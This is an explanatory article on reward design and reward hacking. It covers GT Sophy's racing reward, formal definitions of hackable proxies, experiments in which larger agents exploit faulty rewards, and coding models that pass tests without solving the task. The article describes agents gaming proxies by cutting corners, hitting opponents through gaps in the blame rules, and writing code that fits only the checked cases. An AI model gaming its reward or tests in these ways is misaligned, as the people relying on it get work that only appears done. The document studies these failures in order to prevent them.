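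Both audits come from OpenAI, whose own models compete on these benchmarks, so an independent check would be useful. But the figures for SWE-bench Pro suggest that a pass isn't always good evidence that a model solved the task. If 30 percent of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model that scores 80.3 percent passes about 587, so at least 75 of its passes are on broken tasks. Some of those solutions may still be good, but the score doesn't separate them from the bad ones.

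## What did it take to write a reward that won races?

In October 2021, a racing agent called GT Sophy beat a team of four of the world's best players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation driving game. Sony AI developed the agent with help from the game's maker, Polyphony Digital. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward function with eight terms, none of which refers to winning, finishing place or the finish line. Sony's researchers reached this list over several years, often adding a term after an agent had driven badly without it.

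### Progress in place of lap time

The work started with one car alone on a track, where the goal is a short lap time. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered lap time too sparse a reward, so they rewarded *course progress* instead. At each step, a program finds the point on the track's centre line closest to the car, and the reward is the distance that point has moved along the line since the previous step.

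Rewarding progress along the track doesn't always favour speed. Progress over one lap adds up to the length of the track, so if a run ended at the finish line, a fast lap and a slow one would earn the same total before discounting. Fast and slow laps also earned the same when the invented boat got a point per lap. Fuchs and colleagues used training runs that lasted a fixed 100 seconds, so a car could earn more only by covering more distance in that time.

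Discounting also favours speed, as it did in the boat race, but it discourages braking. Fuchs and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.982 for one of their cars, with ten steps a second. Progress made five seconds from now is then worth

0.982⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

of progress made immediately. A car that brakes for a bend gives up progress now to avoid a crash a few seconds later, and discounting shrinks that benefit. On this reward alone, the cars didn't brake for sharp bends and ground along the walls instead.

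A fixed penalty for touching a wall didn't solve the problem. The car ignored the penalty if it was small, and braked fully and stood still if it was large. Fuchs and colleagues then made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed. An untrained car could now move and scrape a wall slowly without losing much reward. Hitting a wall at twice the speed quadrupled the penalty. With this reward, their agents beat the fastest human lap in three time trials by 0.04 to 0.62 seconds. Two of the trials had more than 52,000 human participants each.

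A more literal reward for speed would subtract a fixed amount at every step until the lap was over. Wurman and colleagues tried a fixed penalty per step on one of their tracks, but they kept course progress for GT Sophy. One difficulty with the fixed penalty is that, under discounting, finishing sooner barely changes the total as measured from the start of a long lap. With their discount factor of 0.9896 and ten steps a second, a penalty of 1 point per step adds up to about 96 discounted points over a 114-second lap, and finishing one second sooner saves only about 0.00007 of a point. In a run of fixed length that didn't stop at the finish line, every policy would receive the same total penalty. With course progress, a faster car gets more reward than a slower one at the next step.

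### Eight terms and three tracks

GT Sophy raced on three tracks in the game: Dragon Trail Seaside, Lago Maggiore and the Circuit de la Sarthe. Wurman and colleagues combined the reward terms in a weighted sum and tuned the weights by hand for each track.

| Term | Points at each step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or zero while the car is off course |
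| Off-course penalty | Minus the time just spent off course, times the speed squared |
| Wall penalty | Minus the time just spent touching a wall, times the speed squared |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Minus the amount each tyre slips, times the angle between its slide and the direction it points |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, minus metres lost |
| Any-collision penalty | −1 if the car touches another car |
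| Rear-end penalty | Minus the square of the speed difference, for each car it hits from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | −1 for a collision that the agent probably caused |

Sarthe's reward differed from the other tracks' in three ways: it added the unsporting-collision penalty, left out the tyre-slip penalty, and based the off-course penalty on speed rather than speed squared. Cars there exceeded 300 km/h, so squaring the speed would have produced very large penalties. Such large values can make training unstable, because the agent's estimates of future reward have to change sharply to fit them.

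The tyre-slip penalty was meant to help the agent learn, since a sliding car is harder to control, but a fast lap may still include some sliding. According to Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022), GT Sophy drifts through a series of bends at Seaside, so the penalty evidently didn't stop it from sliding where this was worthwhile.

Two terms in the reward deal with cutting corners. Wurman and colleagues withheld the progress reward while the car was off course, but this alone may not be enough. Suppose a car earns one point per metre, and a 100-metre bend takes four seconds to drive properly. A car that stays on the track earns 100 points in that time. A car that cuts across the grass takes one second and earns nothing for the bend, but if it then drives at 50 metres a second for the three seconds it saved, it earns 150 points.

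The off-course penalty is meant to remove this advantage. Wurman and colleagues used the game's own rule, which counts a car as off course only when at least three tyres are out of bounds. They would have struggled to work this out from the edges of the track, because kerbs and some of the tarmac beyond the edges often count as in bounds.

At Sarthe, an agent trained without the off-course penalty drove faster laps by ignoring the track limits. Sony AI reports that the game would have given it 28 seconds of penalties. At Maggiore, Wurman and colleagues trained five agents for each version of the reward, and leaving out the penalty raised the average lap time from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. It also raised the share of laps that went outside the track limits from 2 to 10 percent. Corners at Sarthe are particularly easy to cut, which may explain why leaving out the penalty made the agent faster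 there but not at Maggiore.

### Following instead of passing

Once other cars were on the track, progress was no longer a good enough proxy for winning. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, because it could still earn a lot of progress reward without risking a serious crash while overtaking.

The passing bonus gave GT Sophy a reason to overtake. Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, had already rewarded an agent for gaining ground on nearby cars. GT Sophy's version counts opponents up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. If the agent catches a rival 30 metres ahead and pulls 10 metres clear, it gains 40 metres and receives a bonus of 40 before weighting. If the rival then retakes its 30-metre lead, the agent loses 40. Repeatedly trading places with a rival therefore earns nothing overall, and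 the agent has a reason to defend its position.

This bonus is also denser than a reward for each place gained, because the agent earns something for closing the gap even if it doesn't pass. It earns no bonus outside the 60-metre window, so it can't collect more by extending an already safe lead.

Wurman and colleagues switched the passing bonus off in the first and last chicanes at Sarthe, because a car could cut these tight sequences of bends to gain ground on its opponents. In theory, this makes the bonus slightly asymmetric, since a car could let a rival past inside the chicane without losing any bonus, then earn some by passing it again afterwards. Wurman and colleagues don't report an agent doing this, and slowing down to let the rival past would also lose the agent course progress.

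Without any passing bonus, the agents scored worse in team races. But an agent has to be able to drive before it can learn much from such a bonus. Song and colleagues found that training directly on their overtaking reward worked less well than first training the agent to drive fast alone.

### Why fault was hard to write down

The game sends the agent a signal when its car touches another, but the signal doesn't show whether the agent deserves a penalty. In competitive races, judges called stewards decide this by considering the context, such as how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards. Drivers regard a little accidental contact as normal, and the rules are too ambiguous for the researchers to have copied them directly into a program.

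According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), agents at first lost points for every collision, even when another driver had caused it. Some were too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way when they approached. To make the effect clearer, the team trained an agent with a very large collision penalty. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove on alone.

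The team then tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it had caused. They considered training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide who was to blame, but they had too few judged collisions. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and conversations with stewards. Every version had a loophole that let the agent hit an opponent without a penalty. Wurman and colleagues likewise found that when they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

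For example, suppose the car behind always takes the blame for a rear-end collision. This rule is usually fair, but it lets an agent brake suddenly in front of a rival without being penalized. If the rival hits it and spins off, the agent may even earn a passing bonus.

Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public team race, the agents drove against some of Polyphony Digital's best racers. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked aggressively. The feedback was that stewards would throw them out of the real event for poor sportsmanship.

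The team's main change that week was to combine a small penalty for any collision with larger penalties for the worst ones. Because every collision now carried a penalty, the agent couldn't exploit a gap in the blame rules as easily. The general penalty was small enough that the agent didn't avoid other cars altogether. The rear-end penalty grew with the square of the speed difference, so a gentle bump incurred a much smaller penalty than a hard one.

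At Sarthe this still wasn't enough, and raising the any-collision penalty made the agents very timid. The unsporting-collision penalty therefore applies only to certain kinds of contact. On a straight, it covers hitting an opponent from behind or from the side. In a bend, it covers every collision except when an opponent hits the agent's car from behind. This is a rough rule for blame, since an agent is also penalized if another car hits it from the side in a bend.

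When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties, the agents became notably more aggressive. The test drivers and stewards considered all the versions with reduced penalties much too unsportsmanlike.

A penalty for every collision made the early agents too cautious. The final agent was also penalized for every collision but still raced competitively, which Sony AI attributes to better driving and better training opponents. An agent that can safely drive close to another car is less likely to be penalized, so it has less reason to keep its distance.

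In one experiment, the team trained a separate set of five agents against each of three groups of opponents. Agents that had raced only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, because those drivers didn't vary enough to prepare them for other opponents. Agents that had raced against aggressive opponents learned to avoid other cars and weren't competitive. Agents that had raced against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents did best on both collisions and competitiveness. The choice of opponents changed how the agents behaved towards other cars, so a designer who adjusts only the reward may miss the cause of bad driving.

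Practising only against copies of itself would also have left GT Sophy poorly prepared to race people. A human may brake slightly earlier than the agent would, and if the agent is following closely, it can hit the human's car and receive a penalty. Wurman and colleagues point out that Go and chess don't have this problem, because one player's mistake doesn't lead to a penalty for the other.

### A loss and a rematch

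GT Sophy was faster than its human opponents before it could beat them in a team race. In time trials on 2 July 2021, three leading drivers each tried to beat its lap time on a different track. They were slower by about 1.5 seconds at Seaside, 0.2 at Maggiore and 1.8 at Sarthe.

In the team event that day, four copies of GT Sophy raced four top Japanese drivers and lost 86 points to 70. First place was worth 10 points, second 8, third 6, and so on down to 1 for eighth, with double points at Sarthe. GT Sophy led 40 to 38 after the first two races. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) reports that the humans then finished first, second, fifth and seventh at Sarthe, which gave them 48 points to GT Sophy's 30.

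Sony AI traced the loss to three problems:

- One car spun after switching, in the middle of a bend, from a policy for driving alone to a policy for driving in traffic.
- GT Sophy slowed down unnecessarily when an opponent was some 40 to 80 metres ahead, a situation it had rarely met in training.
- It braked and let a human driver pass on the last lap. The opponents it had trained against couldn't catch up once they were behind, so it had little experience of defending.

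None of these problems came mainly from the reward. GT Sophy lost progress reward by slowing down behind a distant car, but its training hadn't given it enough chances to learn this. Over the next 111 days, the team replaced the two policies with one, added training situations and stronger opponents, and wrote new tests for timid driving. Wurman and colleagues describe the reward changes as small.

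GT Sophy won the rematch against the same drivers on 21 October by 104 points to 52. It took the first two places in all three races.

GT Sophy still broke the rules at times. In July, its cars received two penalties and one warning for collisions, while the humans received one penalty. At Sarthe in October, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Both teams also received several smaller penalties for leaving the track. These counts are too small to show whether GT Sophy was more or less sporting than the humans. The result also comes from two days of racing against the same four people, on tracks and in cars that the agents had been specially trained for.

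Wurman and colleagues acknowledge that GT Sophy remained weak at strategy. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, even if this left its opponent room to pass it back. It also tried hard to pass drivers who were about to serve a penalty, instead of waiting for them to slow down. The reward may have contributed, because with GT Sophy's discount factor, a reward 30 seconds away is worth only about 4 percent of an immediate one. The agent therefore had little reason to wait that long for an easier pass.

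### The judgement left outside the reward

The team still had to choose which trained policy would race. They had saved thousands during their experiments, and even after training stopped producing general improvements, successive policies differed in small ways. One might be slightly better at overtaking on a straight but slightly worse in a chicane.

To select policies, the team first compared their lap times, collisions and time spent off course, then tested the remaining ones on particular skills, such as starts and overtaking. A committee reviewed the rankings, plots and videos, and picked a small group that seemed competitive and well behaved. After these policies had raced one another, the committee chose finalists to drive against human testers at Polyphony Digital, whose subjective reports counted towards the final decision.

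The human testers found problems that hadn't appeared in races between agents. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) gives the example of agents that timidly moved aside when a human driver lunged at them from a safe distance. No agent had driven at them like that in training.

The team relied heavily on this judgement for the start at Sarthe, where eight cars accelerate from a standstill and reach a tight chicane almost immediately. The team tried many versions of the reward before the test drivers accepted an agent's starts. In October, GT Sophy used that agent's policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The GT Sophy car in first position still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place before recovering to win.

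The committee and test drivers could reject an agent for bad manners that the reward had failed to discourage, without writing a rule that defined them. The official Gran Turismo website therefore gives the reward too much credit when it describes the researchers as having encoded racing's written and unwritten rules in a complex reward function.

The people judging the policies couldn't have done the reward's job. A time-trial agent practised for more than 45,000 driving hours, which is over 1.6 billion steps at ten steps a second, and only a program could grade that many. The people judged far fewer finished policies, so they could consider context as a steward would. But they could choose only from the policies that training had produced, and in the week before the July race they had to change the reward because the agents were too aggressive.

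### After the races

GT Sophy later became part of Gran Turismo 7, the next game in the series. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026), players could first race against GT Sophy in February 2023, and it became a permanent feature that November. By March 2025 it could drive more than 500 cars, and version 3.0 came out that December as part of a paid expansion.

For the 2021 races, the designers wanted an agent that could beat champions fairly. For the commercial game, they later wanted races that were fun and winnable for beginners as well as experts. An agent that always won would fail at this, and fun is at least as hard to measure as sportsmanship.

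Researchers have reused much of the original reward for new agents. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) combines progress, overtaking and collision terms with penalties for abrupt or inconsistent steering. Its agent drives using camera images and measurements of the car's own motion, and is not given opponents' exact positions. Sony AI reports that the agent consistently finished first against 19 opponents in three settings, even when it started last.

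*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives default reward weights for another agent in Gran Turismo 7: 1.0 for progress and −0.5 for the squared speed difference in a collision. If distance is in metres and speed is in metres per second, the penalty for hitting a car at a difference of 10 metres per second cancels the reward for 50 metres of progress. At a difference of 2 metres per second, it cancels the reward for only 2 metres.

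Blame for a collision remains difficult to define. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which uses language models to write rewards for the game, also lists the terms of a later GT Sophy reward. They include a complex penalty meant to depend on who caused a collision, but also a constant penalty for any contact with another car.

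## When does a proxy stop serving the goal?

GT Sophy's designers had to watch it race to find out that rewarding progress wasn't enough once other cars were on the track. A designer who can list the policies an agent might learn can check in advance whether any of them would rank differently under the proxy than under the goal.

The check comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper from 2022. They call two reward functions *hackable* if at least one pair of policies exists that the two rank in opposite orders. Write J₁(π) for the average total that a policy π earns under the first reward, and J₂(π) for its average total under the second. The rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

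J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the invented race, let one reward be the in-game score and the other be the goal, simplified to 1 for finishing and 0 for anything else. Suppose the boat could learn any of three policies:

| Policy | In-game score | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the race and hit every target | 150 | 1 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 600 | 0 |
| Stay in dock | 0 | 0 |

The score ranks circling above finishing, but the goal ranks them the other way around, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the designer closes the lagoon, the only policies left are finishing and staying in dock. Both rewards rank finishing higher, so the pair is no longer hackable, although the scoring rules haven't changed. A designer therefore can't judge a proxy without knowing which policies the agent could learn.

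A tie alone doesn't make a proxy and its goal a hackable pair. For example, circling scores higher than staying in dock, but the two rank equally under the goal.

It can be hard to guess which simplifications are safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is safe because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the rewarded rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

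Suppose the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, and the designer gives 1 for each. This reward is also safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 to the owner) above the kitchen alone.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A *stochastic policy* can choose its actions partly by chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant, so that every policy earns the same, or both rank all policies identically. Neither exception helps a designer much, since an agent can't learn from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy as the goal does is as hard to write as the goal.

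The race shows why chance matters. If the lagoon is closed, a boat that hits ten targets and stops after two laps scores 100 points but gets 0 on the goal. Among the policies of finishing, stopping after two laps and staying in dock, none scores higher than another while doing worse on the goal.

The pair becomes hackable again if we add a boat that tosses a coin at the start, finishing on heads and staying in dock on tails. This boat averages 75 points and 0.5 on the goal. The pair is hackable because the two-lap boat has more points but a lower value on the goal.

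The coin doesn't have to be fair. The two-lap boat is two thirds of the way from the dock's score to the finisher's score, but it has made no progress toward the goal. A boat that finishes with any probability between 0 and 2/3 therefore scores fewer points than the two-lap boat but does better on the goal. This disagreement would disappear only if the two-lap boat were equally far along on both scales. If that holds for every policy, the two rewards must rank policies the same way.

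This argument needs a policy that remembers the result of the toss. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for policies without memory, using a geometric argument. They also show that the proxy and the goal can still disagree among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, although the disagreements can then be very small. For example, with the lagoon closed, a boat that finishes 99 percent of the time and otherwise stays in dock averages 148.5 points. A boat that finishes 98.5 percent of the time and otherwise stops after two laps averages 149.25 points, even though it finishes less often.

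If the set of policies is finite, as in the table above, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank every policy as the goal does. But training a neural network doesn't restrict the agent to a short list of policies.

The theorem still allows a hackable proxy to serve the goal. With the lagoon closed, the score is still hackable, but finishing earns 150 points, the highest score available, so an agent that maximises points will finish. Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also treats both directions of disagreement between proxy and goal alike, although a policy that would please the designer but earn little reward does no harm if training never finds it. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

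Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that we can't tell from hackability whether the trained policy does good or harm. They propose comparing the policy's value with the *baseline value*, which is what the designer would get without deploying any agent. In the race, the baseline is a boat that stays in dock. Neither a docked boat nor one that circles in the lagoon finishes any races, so if finishing is the only goal, circling wastes an opportunity but does no damage. Circling would fall below the baseline if the goal also counted harm to other boats and the circling boat kept hitting them.

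### Nine proxies and larger agents

Experiments can test whether training finds a bad policy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran some of the first systematic ones in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks: controlling a few self-driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote down a true reward and one or more faulty proxies, nine proxies in all. They trained each agent on a proxy and measured both its proxy reward and its true reward.

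They sorted the faults into three kinds, which they illustrate with traffic:

- *Wrong weights.* The designer wants short journeys and gentle acceleration, includes both in the reward, but counts acceleration too little.
- *Wrong quantity.* The designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed.
- *Wrong scope.* The city measures speed only on highways, so a policy can push the congestion onto local streets.

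Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents got less true reward. In four of those five cases, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, as the agent's behaviour became qualitatively different.

In the clearest example, networks controlled cars merging onto a highway and were rewarded for average speed, a proxy for short journeys. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

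An invented example shows how keeping a car off the highway can raise the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on a 1,000-metre stretch and a tenth is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten drive at 20 metres a second and take 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 25 metres a second and take 40 seconds, and the average speed across all ten rises to 22.5. But if the tenth car takes 300 seconds in total, the average journey time rises to 66 seconds.

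Testing only the smaller networks would not have revealed the problem, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how differently they acted from a policy that people had already checked. Every detector did poorly on at least one task. Given one problematic policy and one acceptable policy on that task, it identified the problematic one less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

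Larger networks were only one way to make an agent more capable. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the pandemic task, more infection testing gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly.

These networks were tiny by current standards. The policy used as the trusted example for merging with the speed proxy had a single hidden layer of four units. The experiments show that a sudden drop can happen, but not at what level of capability it would happen in a modern system.

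Two of the five failures also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall, though many patients would still prefer that treatment. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did badly only because the true reward included a political cost that the proxy left out.

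### Where the proxies held up

The other four proxies caused no such drop as the networks grew. Two of them, one in traffic and one in the pandemic, gave too little weight to part of the goal, but agents trained on them still did well. Underweighting part of a goal does no harm if the best policy stays the same. In the invented boat example, clean racing was the best policy for any collision penalty between about 8.6 and 60.

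In Riverraid, the agent flies a plane along a river and earns points for destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues took the game's score as the true reward but trained agents on a proxy that seems almost opposed to it, which rewarded them for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less, but their scores rose because they flew more skilfully and survived longer, which earned them points at checkpoints. Even this proxy wasn't entirely safe, because a few agents exploited a fault in the simulator that let them survive without really playing.

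The fourth proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying in the game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues list it among the proxies that caused no failure as networks grew. In a separate test, though, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, so a proxy that works in one range of tests may still fail outside it.

GT Sophy's course progress reward is a more practical success. For time trials, the designers had to add penalties to it but never needed to replace it with lap time.

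Pan and colleagues also measured how closely each proxy correlated with the true reward across 30 runs of a policy. Proxies with a very high correlation caused no trouble. But agents exploited several proxies whose correlation was clearly positive both early in training and at the end. Only average speed in the merging task correlated negatively with the true reward. A designer who checked for a positive correlation would have approved most of the proxies that failed.

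### How a correlation disappears

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this problem. They argue that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind, which the paper calls the *base policy*. Among human drivers, for instance, faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation between the proxy and the true goal over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.

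Let P be the proxy reward at a step and T the true reward. Using the means and standard deviations (σ) of both under the base policy, the correlation is

r = average of [(P − mean P) / σ_P] × [(T − mean T) / σ_T]

A reward counts as a proxy only if its correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero, which excludes a reward that is the opposite of the goal. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

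In the boat example, the base policy is an ordinary skipper, and each ten seconds of a run is one step. The true reward is 1 for a step spent racing along the course and 0 otherwise. Racing hits fifteen targets in twelve steps, at 10 points each, for an average of 12.5 points per step, while the lagoon gives 20 points per step.

| Type of stretch | Share of the skipper's time | Points | True reward |
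|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 12.5 | 1 |
| Drifting or aground | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Circling in the lagoon | 1% | 20 | 0 |

Points have a 0.95 correlation with the true reward, but they stop being a good proxy when an agent maximises them. Such an agent will spend all its time in the lagoon, where it gets 20 points per stretch instead of the skipper's 6.45, and its true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.

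The lagoon hardly affected the correlation because the skipper spent only 1 percent of the time there. Training increases whatever behaviour earns the most points, however rare it was before, so it can change the correlation even though the scoring stays the same. If a boat splits its time evenly between racing and the lagoon, the correlation across stretches of its run is −1, because every stretch with more points has less progress.

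### Staying near ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from the base policy. They compare how much time the two policies spend in each situation and on each action. For the three types of stretch, the measure of distance is

χ² = sum of (agent's share)² / (skipper's share) − 1

and the agent maximises

average points − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P × √(1 − r²)

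A stronger correlation makes λ smaller, so the agent can move further from the skipper. In this example, λ is about 1.98. Assume for simplicity that the boat can divide its time however it likes:

| Policy | Average points | Penalty | Points minus penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive like the skipper | 6.45 | 0 | 6.45 | 0.50 |
| Always race | 12.50 | 1.98 | 10.52 | 1.00 |
| Always circle in the lagoon | 20.00 | 19.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
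| Race 94%, circle 6% | 12.95 | 2.10 | 10.85 | 0.94 |

Circling all the time now comes last, because the skipper rarely circled. The best policy is close to the last row, so the boat still visits the lagoon a little more than the skipper did. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the penalised total gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy, but they don't promise to recover the best policy. In this example, the true reward nearly doubles.

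Developers who train language models on human judgements already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares only the actions chosen in each situation. A boat can enter the lagoon with one unusual turn and then steer normally for a lagoon, so a penalty on its actions would be small, while a penalty on the time it spends there would keep growing. In experiments on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin and a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues got more true reward by comparing the time spent in each situation.

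Staying close to ordinary behaviour can rule out good strategies as well as bad ones. If the skipper never went near the lagoon, the skipper's share is zero and the penalty is infinite, which rules out circling. The same penalty also rules out a faster racing line that the skipper never tried.

In their paper on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues also object to using the base policy as the dividing line. A designer can choose any base policy, including an excellent skipper. An agent that does slightly worse than that skipper would then count as reward hacking, even though it may be very useful, and the definition wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that does terribly.

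### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

The designer in this example knows the proxy and its correlation with the goal, but many different goals would fit those facts. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them. They rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. If m is the agent's average on this scale, its guaranteed improvement in true reward is

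r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

measured in standard deviations of the true reward. For the boat that always races, this comes to 0.81, and the actual improvement is 1. For the boat that always circles, it comes to −1, which is exactly how much worse than the skipper it does. An agent trained this way would avoid the lagoon without anyone having told it that the lagoon was bad.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments. It did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty under the least favourable reward and about as well under the actual true reward. The first result is less impressive than it sounds because the new method optimises that measure. In a more informative test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation in the traffic and pandemic environments. Their agents scored higher on average, and varied less, across a wide range of those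 levels.

A designer has to know r to use the formula, but measuring r requires the true reward. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r yet. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

The guarantee also covers only situations that the base policy sometimes reaches. In other situations, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. In theory the penalty keeps the agent out of them, but the program has to estimate χ² from samples, and poorly trained estimators let some agents in anyway. Liu and colleagues left those runs out of their worst-case figures and reported separately how much time the agents spent in such situations. Training the estimator more thoroughly reduced that time considerably.

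### How much information a safe proxy needs

A boat stuck in a lagoon is a harmless failure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a wrong reward would lead to disaster instead. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, and that a designer can usually fix any particular one. But they worry that a very capable agent could find more failures than anyone could list in advance.

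In this model, the designer's true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent gets a proxy reward that is fixed in advance and depends only on the outcome. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that acts at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would do everything it could to bring about outcomes that may look nothing like the world we know. They assume the second is far worse, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, set between the performance levels of the two robots.

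Their main theorem says how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for average performance to reach V. The minimum is

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))] bits

Here q is the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation, and p is the agent's average chance of bringing about the most attainable outcome. The factor 1/p reflects the need for fallback plans, since even a capable agent may be unable to bring about a particular outcome. If p is one in a thousand, the proxy has to identify roughly a thousand safe outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one.

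If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each choice a designer makes between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million choices, which is a large but feasible number.

Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger amounts for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of fallbacks. But for the expression in brackets to give even one terabyte with V at 0.5, q would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on safe outcomes being that rare, which the theorem doesn't establish.

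It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This is false for the race, where finishing in 119 seconds is about as good as finishing in 120. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which the designer can sort outcomes into groups of equal value, and p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. If "finished the race" is one group and a capable boat can almost always finish, p is close to 1 and the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

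The argument that grouping would help the coding agent much less depends on the assumption that the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable. In the race, the wind may rule out any particular second-by-second record and still leave thousands of other ways to finish. Running a company's software is a much less tidy goal than finishing a race, and its groups may be hard to describe and small, though we can't tell from the theorem how small.

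Another assumption is that the true reward is unrelated to which results are attainable, but designers usually ask for things they have some reason to think possible.

The model also leaves out any correction after the agent starts to act. Marklund and colleagues suggest reducing the risk either by making such corrections or by limiting the agent's capabilities. They prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law", that with any amount of information, however small, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than acting without information. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, where an agent gains by moving some distance from the skipper but loses by going all the way to the lagoon. But the proof establishes only that a suitable limit exists, and a designer would still have to find it.

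The three researchers have since changed their definition of catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they call the earlier approach problematic, because it depends on guesses about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. They now use the *orthogonal value*, the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the building game Minecraft, this could be a world filled with random blocks where a city used to be. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if it is no higher than

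η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has undone half of what people had built up, so η is 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase also lowers the value below the baseline, but only slightly. The theorem about bits still uses the old definition.

### Coding models and their tests

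The tests used to reward coding models can reject correct programs, as OpenAI's audits found. They can also accept programs that don't solve the task, because they check a limited number of cases and a model can write code that passes those cases but doesn't work in general.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward to lossy compression. Good code has many qualities, but the reward reduces them to a single result, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. A model trained only on whether its final answer is right earns the same reward for a sound derivation as for a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

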